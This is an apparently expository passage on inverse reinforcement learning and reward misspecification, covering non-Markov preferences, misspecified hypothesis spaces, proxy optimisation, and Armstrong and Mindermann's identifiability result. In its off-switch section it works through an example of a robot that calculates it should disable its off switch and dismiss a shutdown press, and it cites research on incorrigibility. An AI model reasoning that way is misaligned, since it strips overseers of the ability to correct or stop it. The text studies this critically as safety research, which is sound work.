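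Risk-averse preferences can satisfy the four axioms. Someone may prefer a certain total reward of 5 to an even chance of 11 or nothing, which averages 5.5, and a utility function that rises more slowly at high totals can express this preference. The difficulty comes from requiring utility to be a sum of Markov rewards. Skalse and Abate prove that, if the discount factor is at least 0.5, two Markov reward functions that rank every possible trajectory alike must give totals that differ only by a positive scale factor and an added constant. So no Markov reward function can produce a total equal to, for example, the logarithm of another's total.

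In an example from Bowling and colleagues, the agent first receives 0 or 1 at random and then picks 0 or 1 itself. An agent that dislikes variation enough will pick the number it did not receive. As in the tea and coffee case, adding the earlier result to the state solves the problem.

Skalse and Abate's other class, modal tasks, depends on what could happen as well as what does. Their example is an instruction to always be able to return to the start. In any one house, a designer can express this by penalising every place from which the robot can't get back, such as a cellar whose door locks behind it. In another house, the robot may be able to leave the cellar but get trapped on the balcony, so the penalties would have to change. Skalse and Abate prove that an ordinary reward function can always match a modal goal in a given environment, but that no single one matches it in all environments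 unless the modal part makes no difference. This is a serious loss for IRL, because the advantage of learning a goal over copying behaviour was that the goal would still apply when the environment changed.

They do not establish how much a machine loses by using the nearest Markov reward for a goal that no Markov reward expresses exactly. The loss may often be small.

### When a person has no ranking

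The theorem also assumes completeness, and when that assumption fails, even a utility function over whole histories is not enough. Suppose a woman has two job offers, one near her parents and one abroad, and cannot say that either is better. If she is indifferent, a raise of £100 on either offer should settle the matter, since any utility function that gives two options the same number gives the improved one a higher number. If she still cannot choose after the raise, the two offers were not equal for her, and no utility function can represent her preferences.

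Bowling and colleagues acknowledge that being indifferent between two options is different from having no preference, and mention the philosopher Ruth Chang's work on whether people can compare virtues such as justice and mercy. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (2024) cites experiments in which people had incomplete preferences, and concludes that utility functions at best approximate what people prefer. Some critics go further and reject utility altogether as a representation of human values.

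The usual ways of collecting data hide the problem. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (2025) objects that the preference data behind current AI systems come from people who must pick one of two options and are not allowed to say that they cannot compare them. A fully rational person can therefore look only partly rational. A learner that assumes Boltzmann-rational choice would take the woman's wavering between the jobs as evidence that they are worth nearly the same to her, or that she chooses carelessly.

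A reward function also cannot represent cyclic preferences, which can arise from pooling the rankings of people who are each consistent. Suppose Ann ranks tea above coffee above water, Ben ranks coffee above water above tea, and Carol ranks water above tea above coffee. Two of the three prefer tea to coffee, two prefer coffee to water, and two prefer water to tea. No reward function can match all three majorities, because it would have to reward tea more than coffee, coffee more than water, and water more than tea. *The Representation-Rationalizability Tradeoff in Reward Learning* (2026) uses such a cycle to show that a reward model may fail to fit pooled preferences even if it can distinguish every option.

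### When the person is wrong about the world

The discussion so far has assumed that the person and the machine agree about what each action does. *Expectation Alignment* (Mechergui and Sreedharan, 2024) drops this assumption. It describes a person's expectations as limits on how often the robot should visit certain states, such as never visiting a dangerous one. A reward function is acceptable to her if every policy she thinks the robot might adopt under it would meet her expectations in the world as she believes it to be. The reward function is misspecified if some policy that is optimal in the robot's own model fails to meet her expectations.

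Their first theorem is that there may be no reward function that is both acceptable to the supervisor and correctly specified for the robot. In their example, a robot can press one of two switches. One leads to a safe end state and the other to an unsafe one, but the supervisor has mistaken each for the other. Every reward function she would approve makes the robot press the switch she believes is safe, which is actually the unsafe one. A reward function that made the robot press the safe switch would look to her like an instruction to do something dangerous.

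The example is narrower than the theorem may sound, because in their model a reward attaches to an action in a state and the robot can do nothing once it reaches an end state. The designer can therefore only reward pressing one switch or the other. If a reward could attach to arriving in the safe state, it would work in both her model and the robot's. The form of the candidates in Θ therefore matters more when the person may be mistaken. If Θ contains only rewards for presses, a learner that sees her press the unsafe switch and does not know that she is confused will conclude that she likes pressing it. Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest that the robot should try to recover her expectations, which carry over from her model to its own, and then look for a policy that satisfies them.

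### Rewards that depend on everything

A reward can express several of these preferences if it may depend on more of the past. It must depend on a record of one drink for the person who wants one tea and one coffee, and on a running total for the risk-averse agent. If the designer lets the reward depend on the whole history, von Neumann and Morgenstern's four axioms are enough without the fifth.

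The drawback is that, whatever a person does, some reward function now fits it. The research group AI Impacts, in *Coherence arguments imply a force for goal-directed behavior*, gives the example of a creature that just twitches on the ground. It maximises a utility function that returns 1 if the creature does whatever it in fact does in each situation. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* raises the same objection to a utility function that assigns 1 only to the observed sequence, and describes utility functions as more expressive than rewards "but insufficiently constrained".

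A reward function over histories can fit choices that seem to violate the axioms of rational choice, because the axioms apply to outcomes and a history can describe an outcome in as much detail as we like. Suppose a person picks tea over coffee, then coffee over water, then water over tea. She seems to violate transitivity. But if the history records what was on offer each time, the outcomes are "tea when the alternative was coffee" and so on, and a utility function that gives a point for each of her three choices makes them consistent.

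A learner that uses the full set also depends on its prior to predict anything. If it gives equal probability to every possible sequence of drinks over eleven visits, even after ten teas in a row it gives tea a probability of one half on the eleventh visit, the same as before the first.

A comment on *What is ambitious value learning?*, Rohin Shah's post on whether machines could learn everything that humans care about, defends the broad claim while accepting all this. People often object that humans have no true utility function because their actions contradict one another. The comment replies that one could in theory rank all sequences of actions, take the best, and find a utility function for which it is optimal. This is correct if such a ranking exists, but the ranking has to come first, and the utility function only records its top entry. The reply may show that there is a utility function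 worth trying to learn, but it gives an observer no reason to think that the person's behaviour reveals it.

Markov rewards have the same problem. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* shows that a Markov reward can express any policy that picks one fixed action in each state, by assigning +1 to that action and −1 to every other. Skalse and Abate likewise call expressing a single such policy "rather trivial". Although no Markov reward can express how the tea and coffee drinker ranks her routines, for each routine she might follow there is a Markov reward that fits it. An observer who only watches her have tea every morning and coffee every afternoon would find a Markov reward that explains this perfectly, and would not learn that she would be just as happy the other way round.

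If the designer makes the set broad enough to be certain that it contains a reward function for the person, it contains one for every possible way of behaving, so we learn nothing about the person from knowing that theirs is in the set. But narrowing the set enough to rule something out may exclude what the person wants.

Many positions lie between the two extremes. *The syntax and semantics of goals* (Abel and Ho, 2026) compares ways of writing down goals by what they can express and how easy they are to compute with. Several express more than Markov rewards do but still have a definite structure, including strict priorities, constraints, rules in temporal logic, and short programs that produce rewards. A rule such as "one tea and one coffee a day" is easy to write in some of these, but most imaginable orders of drinks have no short description in any of them.

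The data needed to identify a person's reward function grows quickly as the set of candidates gets broader. If what a person wants to drink depends only on her last drink, there are two situations and four possible rules, and ten visits may well be enough to identify hers and predict the eleventh. If it depends on her last three drinks, there are eight situations and 256 rules. Only seven of the ten visits have three drinks before them, so at least one situation never comes up. A designer who assumes that only the last drink matters, or only the last three, is making a claim about the person that the theorem does not support and that may be false.

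## What happens when the person wants something outside the set?

If such a claim is false, the person's reward function may lie outside the hypothesis space Θ, and the space is then misspecified. Applying Bayes' rule does not reveal this, because the rule always divides a total probability of 1 among the candidates in Θ, and usually one of them ends up with nearly all of it.

### The least bad candidate

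Suppose the learner's only candidates are A, which values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and B, which does the reverse, but the person takes whichever cup is nearer. Over ten visits, the tea happens to be nearer seven times, so the learner records seven teas and three coffees. With β = 1 and equal priors, the odds of A against B are e⁷⁻³ = e⁴, about 55 to 1, and the learner gives A a probability of about 0.98.

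The learner also predicts well while the kitchen stays the same. Under candidate A she would take tea 73% of the time, and she actually takes it 70% of the time. If someone then moves the cups so that the coffee is always nearer, she wants coffee every day, but a robot acting on the learner's conclusion goes past it to fetch the tea.

More data of the same kind makes the problem worse. If the tea is nearer on 70% of visits, the log odds rise by 0.4 per visit on average, so after 100 visits the odds are around e⁴⁰ to 1. Each coffee after the move lowers the log odds by 1, so the learner needs about four coffees to get back to even odds if the move comes after ten visits, and about forty if it comes after a hundred.

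Statisticians worked out the general result long ago. Berk (1966), in *Limiting Behavior of Posterior Distributions when the Model is Incorrect*, drops the assumption that one of the candidates is true. He shows that, under certain conditions, the posterior distribution (the probabilities after the evidence) ends up confined to a set of candidates he calls the asymptotic carrier. When the model is correct, the carrier contains only the true value. Otherwise it depends on the model, on which candidates the prior allows, and on how the observations really arise. Kleijn and van der Vaart (2006), in *Misspecification in Infinite-Dimensional Bayesian Statistics*, show that the posterior concentrates near the candidates with the smallest Kullback–Leibler divergence from the truth, which measures how much worse a candidate predicts the data, on average, than the true distribution does. If we count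 only which drink she takes, the divergence is about 0.002 for A and 0.40 for B, and the difference is the 0.4 by which the log odds rise on each visit.

So the least bad candidate is the one that best predicts the person's behaviour under the conditions observed so far. The calculation does not include how well she would fare if a machine acted on that candidate. Sometimes the best predictor also serves her well, as when some weighted sum of features comes close to her true reward in every state and Abbeel and Ng's bound applies. Candidate A is not close in this sense, because it is wrong by a whole cup whenever the coffee is nearer.

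Berk also found that the carrier may contain several candidates and that the posterior need not settle on one of them. Suppose a coin toss decides which drink is nearer on each visit. A and B then fit equally badly, and the lead of teas over coffees wanders up and down. After 100 visits a lead of ten in either direction is not unusual, and it gives odds of about 22,000 to 1 for one candidate over the other. The learner will then put almost all its probability on her preferring one drink, and much later it may put almost all of it on the other.

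### Misfit that looks like noise

A learner could try to notice that none of its candidates fits. Bobu, Bajcsy and colleagues, a group at Berkeley, develop this idea for robots in *Learning under Misspecified Objective Spaces* (2018) and a longer version, *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). They object that even methods that track uncertainty consider only which candidate is right, not whether any of them is.

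To address this, they infer β together with θ instead of fixing β in advance. If some candidate explains what the person did, the probability concentrates on that candidate at a high β. If no candidate does, every one of them fits best at a β near zero, as though the person were acting at random. They scale every weight vector to the same length so that strong preferences aren't mistaken for a high β.

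In their demonstration study, 12 people guided a seven-jointed robot arm by hand as it carried a cup of coffee from a cupboard shelf to a table, past a laptop. The robot's candidate reward functions combined three features with different weights: the efficiency of the movement and the cup's distances from the table and the laptop. The robot considered 19 combinations of weights, each with nine possible values of β from 0.01 to 100.

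When the researchers asked people to keep the cup away from the laptop, 10 of the 12 demonstrations led the robot to the right weights with high confidence. The researchers then asked them to keep the cup away from their own bodies, but distance from the body was not among the robot's features. The robot correctly spread the probability almost evenly over all the weights, at the lowest values of β.

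Two other tests went less well. With a different starting position, some of the paths that avoided the person's body also avoided the laptop, and from any one of these the robot inferred with high confidence that the person cared about the laptop. Its confidence was low after all 12 demonstrations were combined, though the laptop weights still had a slight advantage. In the last test, people had to keep the cup close to the table, which was among the robot's features. The best path by the robot's measure drops to the table at once and then runs just above it, but most people lowered the cup gradually, so a single demonstration looked like noise. The 12 demonstrations combined did identify the right weights. With little data, the method can therefore be confident when the person wants something outside the set and doubtful when they want something inside it. In these tests, combining more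 people's demonstrations reduced both errors.

A push on a moving arm gives the robot less information than a whole demonstration. For pushes, Bobu and colleagues compare the person's effort with the least effort that would have changed the robot's known features by the same amount. Suppose effort is the square of force, the only feature is height above the table, and a person pushes the arm 3 units down and 4 sideways. Her effort is 25, but pushing 3 units straight down would have taken only 9, so she was probably not trying to change the height. Their estimate of β is inversely proportional to the excess effort, here 16. Had she pushed 3 units down and only half a unit sideways, the excess would have been 0.25 and the estimate 64 times as high. The robot compares the estimate with those from earlier pushes whose purpose the researchers knew and calculates the probability that its features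 can explain the new push. The lower that probability, the more it shrinks its usual update.

They tested this on another 12 people, who corrected the arm with the new method and with one that kept β fixed, without knowing how either worked. The arm carried the cup too high in some tasks and at the wrong angle in others, and the robot only sometimes had the relevant feature. Where it lacked the feature, the new method kept the arm significantly closer to the path the person was supposed to teach (p = 0.001). Where it had the feature, the methods did not differ significantly (p = 0.9991). Participants also reported less unintended learning with the new method (p = 0.0046). They did not rate it significantly better at completing the task or at understanding what they wanted, which is not surprising, because a robot without a feature for the cup's angle cannot learn to hold it upright. The method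 only stops the robot from learning something false about something else. The sample was small, and 10 of the 12 people had a technical background.

Perhaps the biggest limitation, according to Bobu and colleagues, is that when the person wants something outside the set but some candidate still explains her behaviour fairly well, the robot mistakes the misfit for slight noise. This will happen more often with more expressive sets, and only plentiful and varied data can expose it. Their method also can't tell a wrong set from a wrong behaviour model.

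The tea example shows how easily a learner can mistake misfit for noise. If the learner estimates β along with θ, the best fit under candidate A is the β at which e^β/(e^β + 1) = 0.7, which is ln(7/3), or about 0.85. That is close to the value of 1 the learner originally assumed, so it gives no sign of a problem. She looks like an ordinary tea drinker who sometimes takes the wrong cup. Another hundred visits of the same kind would make the estimate more precise without moving it towards zero. Her "mistakes" all happened when the coffee was nearer, which suggests they are not noise, but a learner that does not record where the cups are cannot detect this pattern.

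### When the rest of the model is wrong

A learner can also fail to identify the person's reward function, even when it is in Θ, because it has misunderstood her situation. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Steinhardt and Evans describe how a learner can be wrong about what she is able to do, what she knows or what she is planning.

If a learner assumes that someone has an option she does not have, it will conclude that she rejected it. If the coffee machine is broken and the learner does not know, a week of drinking tea looks like a strong preference for tea. Even deciding what counts as an action can involve a judgement about values. Steinhardt and Evans imagine a video in which someone attacks a pilot, who hits back by reflex. Labelling the blow as an action, like steering the plane, relies on the assumption that it reveals something about what the pilot wants. More video cannot test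 that assumption, because video does not show the mental processes behind the blow.

Mistakes about what the person knows are probably more common. If someone walks to a café that has already closed, and the learner assumes she knew it was closed, it will infer that she wanted a walk. If someone keeps forgetting a password and resetting it, the learner may infer that they enjoy resetting passwords.

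Steinhardt and Evans give the example of a person who spends 99 days on a boring task to achieve something important on day 100. A learner that assumes she enjoys boring tasks will predict her correctly 99% of the time. A learner that has the right goal for her could be right every time, but small errors about how the tasks lead to the goal could bring it below 99%, and a procedure that selects for accuracy would then choose the wrong explanation. Steinhardt and Evans think it is reasonable to object that the details of how she works would reveal her purpose, but they are not reassured. Linguistic theory, for example, suggested that tree-structured models of language should predict the next word better than models that treat a sentence as a chain, but the chain models did better. The data may not help much either, since most records cover short stretches of many people's lives. Even when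 a company has years of data on one person, the data may show her reading course notes online but not the exam she was studying for.

They also simulated a learner watching Alice, who has nine days to finish a tedious task and leaves it until the last day. The learner assumes that she acts optimally apart from random noise. After six days it is very confident that the task is worth less to her than the effort. When she finishes, its estimate jumps back to about where it began, because it attributes her whole record to noise. A learner that allows for a human tendency to overweight immediate costs never becomes confident that she does not care. The error here is in the behaviour model, not in Θ, but the noise term hides it as it did with the cups.

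Confusing a means with an end matters more once a machine acts on the result. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (2025) analyses a case in which reaching the real goal earns a large reward, M, but then forces the agent to spend a very long time elsewhere, so the average reward from pursuing the goal is low. Suppose the learned reward also gives a little credit to a state that is useful only as a step towards the goal. An agent that stays in that state can collect M/20 per step on average, which is more than it gets by pursuing the goal. The policy that maximises the learned reward therefore stays there, because an error that is small compared with M can still be large compared with the average reward any policy can earn.

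### Optimising a reward with something missing

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) examines how much harm can result from leaving something out of a reward function. In its model, a person cares about L attributes of the world and always prefers more of each. Resources are limited, so past a certain point more of one attribute means less of another. The person gives a robot a proxy, a reward function that increases with each attribute it includes but leaves out at least one. The robot increases the proxy as far as the resources allow.

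If this process settles at a final state, every attribute the proxy leaves out must be at its minimum there. Otherwise the robot could reduce an omitted attribute a little more, use the freed resources to increase one that the proxy includes, and raise the proxy further.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell give the example of a system that recommends content online. The designer cares about advertising revenue, the quality of engagement, the diversity of content and the well-being of the community. Her utility is the sum of the four, and their squares may add up to at most 100. Suppose that revenue and quality start at 1, diversity and well-being start at 7, and no attribute can fall below zero, so her utility starts at 16. If the proxy includes only revenue and quality, and the system shifts resources evenly to them from the other two, her utility first rises to 20, when all four attributes are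 at 5. Then it falls to about 14, when diversity and well-being reach zero. In their own version, Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell found that she eventually ends up worse off than at the start whichever two attributes the proxy includes.

The loss here is modest because nothing can go below zero. Their main theorem covers cases where an omitted attribute can fall much further. For any utility level u, however low, the person ends up at u or below if some omitted attribute can fall far enough, whichever attributes the proxy mentions and however the robot optimises it. The theorem holds exactly when, for every u, the possible states with utility of at least u form a compact set. Loosely, this means that moving far enough in any direction leads to a state that is either impossible or worse than u.

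Diminishing returns are enough to meet this condition if the attributes contribute separately to her utility and to resource use, and the resources needed for another unit of any attribute never approach zero. Each additional unit of an attribute has to be worth less and less to her relative to the resources it uses. This is plausible for many things people want, but not inevitable. If one unit of revenue always displaced one unit of well-being and was always worth twice as much to her, the robot could keep trading well-being for revenue forever and she would keep gaining.

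In their model the person supplies the proxy, whereas an IRL learner fits weights to a list of features. But if the list is incomplete, the learner also produces a reward that omits something she cares about, however accurately it fits the weights. This makes Russell's aim of leaving nothing out look more important. The theorem describes where unlimited optimisation leads, so it does not imply that every omission does harm, and in the example the robot helps at first. *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (2026) lists the paper among several that discuss limiting a system's optimisation power as a way to reduce such risks.

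Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell consider two other remedies. If the robot keeps every omitted attribute unchanged, any gain in a suitable proxy is a real gain, but the robot must then avoid affecting things that nobody has listed. Alternatively, the person can replace the proxy at regular intervals. If the robot may waste resources, the best outcome she can guarantee comes from switching it off immediately, because it might wreck an omitted attribute for a tiny improvement in an included one. If it never wastes resources, and the proxy includes the attributes that currently matter most to her relative to the resources they require, then small enough steps make her better off. Combining the remedies leads to the best possible state.

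Revising an incomplete objective has a precedent in law and economics. *Incomplete Contracting and AI Alignment* (2018) argues that it is routinely impossible to specify a reward perfectly, and compares the problem to writing a contract. Parties who cannot foresee everything may knowingly leave gaps for someone else, such as a court, to fill later with better information.

Replacing the proxy works only if the robot changes the world slowly enough for the person to react and does not interfere when she tries to change its objective.

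### Will the machine let her correct it?

Uncertainty about what a person wants can give a machine a reason to let that person switch it off. *The Off-Switch Game* (2016) presents a simple model of this. A robot has a plan, and it can carry out the plan at once, bypassing the person (for instance by disabling its off switch), switch itself off, or wait and let her decide whether to switch it off. The robot's only objective is to maximize her utility, but it does not know exactly what that is.

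Suppose the plan is worth +1 to her if the robot is right about what she wants, −1 if it is wrong, and 0 if she switches the robot off. The robot assigns probability q to being wrong. If it acts at once, the expected value is (1 − q) − q = 1 − 2q. If it waits and she always decides correctly, the expected value is 1 − q, because she stops the plan whenever it is bad. So waiting is better whenever q is above zero. If she decides wrongly with probability p, the expected value of waiting is (1 − q)(1 − p) − qp = 1 − p − q. This is more than 1 − 2q exactly when p is less than q, so the robot should defer to her as long as it is more likely to be wrong than she is.

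*A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) describes the original result as a fine balance. A robot has less incentive to let a person switch it off if it is too certain and knows the person is irrational, but if it is too uncertain, it defers so much that it is of little use.

With a misspecified Θ, the robot can become certain when it should not be. For example, a robot with the tea learner's beliefs after the ten visits might plan to fetch the tea when the coffee is nearer. It gives B, the only candidate on which this plan is bad, a probability of 0.018. It also assumes β = 1, which implies that a person choosing between two options whose values differ by 1 picks the worse one 27% of the time. Since 0.27 is well above 0.018, the robot calculates that it does better to disable the switch. If she does get to press it, the robot will probably treat that as one of her mistakes.

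If we add candidate C, which values the nearer cup, with a prior of only 0.01, then after the same ten visits C has a probability of 0.285. The total probability that fetching the tea is a mistake is then about 0.30, just above 0.27, so the robot waits for her. With more visits, C becomes more probable than A, and the robot no longer plans to fetch the tea.

Shah's reply to Yudkowsky's problem of fully updated deference is that a machine with nothing left to learn would know enough to do well by people. That seems right if the machine's set includes candidate C. Without C, the machine also concludes that it has nothing left to learn, but it is sure of something false. The reply therefore depends on the set containing the person's reward function or one close to it.

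A machine is corrigible if it cooperates when its creators try to correct it or shut it down. *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework* (Carey, 2017) presents scenarios in which errors in the set of reward functions remove a machine's incentive to follow shutdown commands. *AI Research Considerations for Human Existential Safety (ARCHES)* (2020) cites this result as showing that uncertainty about the reward function does not make a machine corrigible if that uncertainty is badly specified. Carey argues for machines that would obey a shutdown command under weaker assumptions. For example, they might depend only on one small, verified module working correctly, rather than on an entire prior and reward function. He also discusses difficulties with simple ways of doing this, and his paper is more a statement of what is needed than a solution.

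*Should Robots be Obedient?* (Milli, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues, 2017) analyzes when a robot should follow orders. At each step, a person who knows her preferences but sometimes errs gives the robot an order, and the robot learns about her preferences from these orders. If its model of her is right, a robot that acts on its average estimate of her preference weights does at least as well as one that always obeys. Its advantage comes entirely from the orders it disobeys, and in the long run it is largest with people who err a lot.

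They then used simulated people to test what happens when the robot's model is wrong. A robot whose model lacked some of the features the person cared about obeyed less than it should have, and could do worse than a blindly obedient one. A robot with extra, irrelevant features obeyed more, and still did better than a blindly obedient one. This is because each feature gives the robot another way to make sense of an order. Suppose there are two features, and three actions whose feature values are (−1, −1), (0, 0) and (1, 1). The last action is best if the two weights add up to a positive number, and the first is best if they add up to a negative number. If the middle action is "stay where you are", a robot that acts on its estimate of the weights will not follow an order to stay, except perhaps when the estimated weights cancel exactly, even if the person has an excellent reason for the order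 that involves a third feature.

Milli and colleagues conclude that designers who want robots to err on the side of obedience should give them more complex models. This argument for a broader Θ does not depend on the broader set containing the true reward function. They also propose a test for missing features. A robot that acts on the single candidate that best fits the person's orders should nearly always obey the first order, because the best-fitting candidate after one order is normally one that makes that order optimal. If such a robot is about to disobey the first order, it probably lacks a feature and should obey instead.

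Bobu and colleagues suggest several responses to input that a robot cannot explain. A robot working jointly with someone might stop and ask her what she means, while one that helps her as it carries out its own task might ignore the correction and carry on. Ignoring a stray knock on the arm is sensible, but Carey worries about a robot ignoring an attempt to stop the arm. The measure of confidence is the same in both cases, so the designer has to decide separately which kinds of input the robot should obey even when none of its candidate reward functions explains them.

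Recent work on corrigible assistance leaves this problem open. Lazarski and Fernández Fisac prove that, in certain games, a robot that expects the person to choose informative moves will let her achieve any goal in Θ, whatever probabilities it started with. The proof assumes that her true goal is in that set. They also exclude actions that are very unlikely under every candidate, because a robot that saw one would typically lose confidence and choose not to act.

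But a person whose goal is missing from the set can act just as someone with a goal in the set would. In their block-building game, two blocks are already stacked, and the robot considers one shape that needs two more blocks at the side and another that needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants a straight column of four and puts the third block on top. The robot was unsure which of the two shapes she wanted, but her move makes it nearly certain, wrongly, that she wants the second, so it adds the last block at the side.

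## Can a person's behaviour show that the set is wrong?

The person's move in the block-building game gave the robot no evidence that its set was wrong, because someone with a goal in the set might have made the same move. A learner can discover the error from her behaviour only if she does something that no candidate predicts. But a reward function predicts behaviour only when combined with an assumption about how people choose their actions.

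Suppose Θ contains only candidate A, which values tea more, and candidate B, which values coffee more, and a person takes tea on Monday and coffee on Tuesday. If she always takes the drink she values more, neither candidate fits both choices, so Θ is wrong. But an observer could keep Θ by supposing that on Tuesday she picked up the wrong cup, mistook the coffee for tea, or found that the tea had run out. Her choices test Θ only in combination with a behaviour model and assumptions about her beliefs and options, so the observer can always reject one of these instead of Θ.

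This is the Duhem–Quine problem in philosophy of science, and it affects every theory to some extent. An astronomer whose prediction fails may blame the telescope, but she can check it by pointing it at something whose position she already knows. There is an argument that no further observation of behaviour could provide such a check for theories of human wants.

### Every reward function fits every behaviour

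Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, describe a person as a pair (p, R). R is her reward function, and p is a planner, their term for the behaviour model, which turns any reward function into a policy. The planner contains all her rationality, biases and errors. Her behaviour is then

π = p(R)

They assume the observer knows all of π, including what she would do in situations that never arise. A pair (p, R) is compatible with her behaviour if p(R) = π.

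Their first theorem has a one-line proof. For any policy π, let p be the planner that produces π whatever reward function it receives. Then p(R) = π for every reward function R. So if the observer may choose the planner freely, every reward function is compatible with every behaviour, and nothing the person does can count against any Θ. Even if Θ contains only candidate B, the love of coffee, a lifetime of drinking tea would not show that Θ is wrong.

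Here are three pairs that fit someone who takes tea every morning:

- She values tea at 1 and coffee at 0, and takes whichever she values more.
- She values tea at −1 and coffee at 0, and takes whichever she values less.
- She values both at 0, and has a built-in habit of taking tea.

All three make the same prediction about what she will drink on every morning of her life. A robot designed to please her should bring tea if the first pair is right and coffee if the second is, but it need not bring either if she only has a habit.

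The ambiguities in the spilling kettle example were milder. The observer knew roughly how the person turned wants into actions, so watching her use a different kettle could distinguish between the candidates. Watching her use more kettles cannot resolve Armstrong and Mindermann's ambiguity, because compatible pairs of planner and reward function predict the same actions with every kettle.

A robot also cannot find a policy that is safe whatever the person wants. Armstrong and Mindermann apply an existing theorem about corrupted rewards, which shows that every policy falls short of the best one by at least half of the largest possible shortfall on some reward function. Suppose the person may value tea at 1 and coffee at −1, or the reverse. A robot that always brings tea could fall short by 2, the largest possible shortfall. A robot that tosses a coin falls short by 1 on average either way,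 and no policy can guarantee a smaller shortfall.

Knowing how an agent works inside does not necessarily help either. In a post on the AI Alignment Forum, Armstrong imagines an agent whose entire program is to keep pressing one button until an outsider presses a switch, then press a second button until the outsider presses the switch again, and so on. We could say that the agent wants the first button pressed and that the switch acts on it like coercive brain surgery. We could also say that it wants the second button pressed and that the switch frees it from annoying social obligations, or that the switch changes which button gives it pleasure.

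### Does the simplest explanation win?

Scientists usually choose among theories that fit the data by preferring a simple one. Armstrong and Mindermann's main result is that this preference, known as Occam's razor, does not solve the problem here, even though "She hates tea and always does what she hates" sounds like a needlessly complicated account of a tea drinker. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that produces it, as Russell's universal prior does.

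The intended pair is the one that matches our own judgement of what the person wants and where she goes wrong. A few extra instructions turn its shortest program into a program for the "habit" pair. They run the planner on the reward function to get her policy π, wrap π in a planner that ignores its input, and attach a reward function that is zero everywhere. The shortest program for the habit pair is therefore at most a few instructions longer than the one for the intended pair. The same method produces a pair in which the reward function gives a point for whatever she does, like the one for the creature that twitches on the ground, and the planner collects the points. Negating both the planner and the reward function in any compatible pair gives another compatible pair of about the same length.

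This proves only that the unwanted pairs are nearly as simple as the intended one, not that they are simpler. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that the intended pair is a good deal longer, but they label this a conjecture. One reason they give is that it has to specify people's biases in detail. In one experiment, people's willingness to pay for goods depended on the last digits of their social security numbers, and the effect seemed to be stronger for chocolate than for wine, so the planner has to encode how much stronger. They also point out that judgements about what is rational vary between cultures, and sometimes within one person from one conversation to the next. Philosophers and economists have also long searched, without success, for a method for inferring what people want from their behaviour.

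These are reasons to think the intended pair is complex, but the conjecture depends on how its complexity compares with that of the shortest program for her behaviour. If she really has wants and a biased way of pursuing them, the shortest program may be one that specifies both and runs them. The "habit" pair would then contain the intended pair's program plus some extra code. Under the universal prior, twenty bits of extra code would make the "habit" pair about a million times less probable than the intended pair.

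The conjecture's reasoning also seems to imply that simplicity is useless in physics, which few people believe. Physicists explain events by laws and initial conditions, and one could always replace their laws with a single law that lists the events.

Defenders of the conjecture can reply that physicists mainly want to predict events, whereas splitting behaviour into wants and a planner does not help predict behaviour that the observer already knows. *preferences as an instinctive stance* makes a similar distinction, between attributing preferences to people to predict them and doing so to satisfy them. The intended pair of wants and planner also contains information about how far each of the person's actions falls short of what she wants. Unless some short recipe can extract this information from her behaviour, the pair must be longer than the program for the behaviour alone.

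Which side is right depends on how brains produce behaviour, which the paper does not settle. If the brain has no separate parts that correspond to wants and to planning, its shortest description may not contain a reward function.

The objection is much weaker against the pair with the minus signs. A planner that picks the lowest value takes about as long to describe as one that picks the highest, and the same is true of a reward function and its negative. So even if simplicity rules out mere habit, we cannot use it to tell whether she likes tea and chooses well or dislikes tea and chooses as badly as possible.

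Other measures of simplicity don't obviously help. Armstrong and Mindermann consider measures that also penalise running time, and sketch a proof that the unwanted pairs still score well. Limiting only the reward function's complexity fails because the "habit" pair has the simplest possible reward function, and limiting only the planner's fails because the planner that collects points is very simple. Requiring the two parts to be about equally complex would still allow mixtures, such as a pair in which a person acts from habit in the mornings and wants whatever she happens to do in the afternoons. Rohin Shah, in a note introducing Armstrong's post, says that the proof is specific to Kolmogorov complexity, but he thinks it suggests that the usual machine-learning penalties on complicated models would also be insufficient.

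### Assumptions that behaviour cannot supply

People judge each other's wants all the time and often agree, so Armstrong and Mindermann do not conclude that nobody can know what anybody wants. Since the theorem applies to people too, their judgements must rely on shared assumptions that go beyond simplicity and that they did not learn from observation. Armstrong and Mindermann call these normative assumptions, because they encode beliefs about which reward functions are likely and what counts as roughly rational behaviour.

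Such an assumption can be very weak. Suppose the learner again has candidates A and B but doesn't know whether β is 1 or −1, where a negative β means that the person tends to take the drink she values less. If both values of β are equally probable, the probability of A stays at 0.5 however many teas she takes, because a tea lover with β = 1 and a coffee lover with β = −1 behave identically. If the learner gives β = −1 a probability of only 0.1, three teas raise the probability of A to 0.86. Further teas take it towards 0.9 but never past it, because the learner's confidence that she likes tea can't exceed its initial confidence that people tend to take what they like. The usual method is certain from the start that people tend to do this, because it assumes that β is positive.

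We still need assumptions if we ask her what she wants, because speaking is also behaviour and π already includes it. Suppose she says, "I like tea. I only took the coffee because I was half asleep." This seems to be evidence about the split itself, since it separates a want from a mistake. But someone who disliked tea and did everything as badly as possible would say the same, because an honest answer would get her the coffee. Her words help only if we assume that people usually tell the truth about what they want. Almost everyone would accept that assumption, and it rules out many pairs, but no record of her behaviour could establish it.

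Evidence about how a person reaches a decision can also help. In a poker example from Armstrong and Mindermann, Alice holds a full house and has to decide whether to call. Bob can beat her only if he holds two particular cards, but he has been betting very confidently. She calls. She may want the money and be relying on the odds, which favour her, or she may want to flatter Bob by letting him win and be relying on his confidence, which suggests that she will lose. Her call fits both reward functions, although they are exact opposites. If we could see whether her decision procedure estimated her chances from the cards or from Bob's manner, we would know which she wanted. But we would first have to know which part of the procedure represented the cards, which is itself a hard problem for a human brain.

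We could also watch what Alice does when she already knows Bob's hand. This works well in practice, though we have to assume she is trying to get what she wants in both games.

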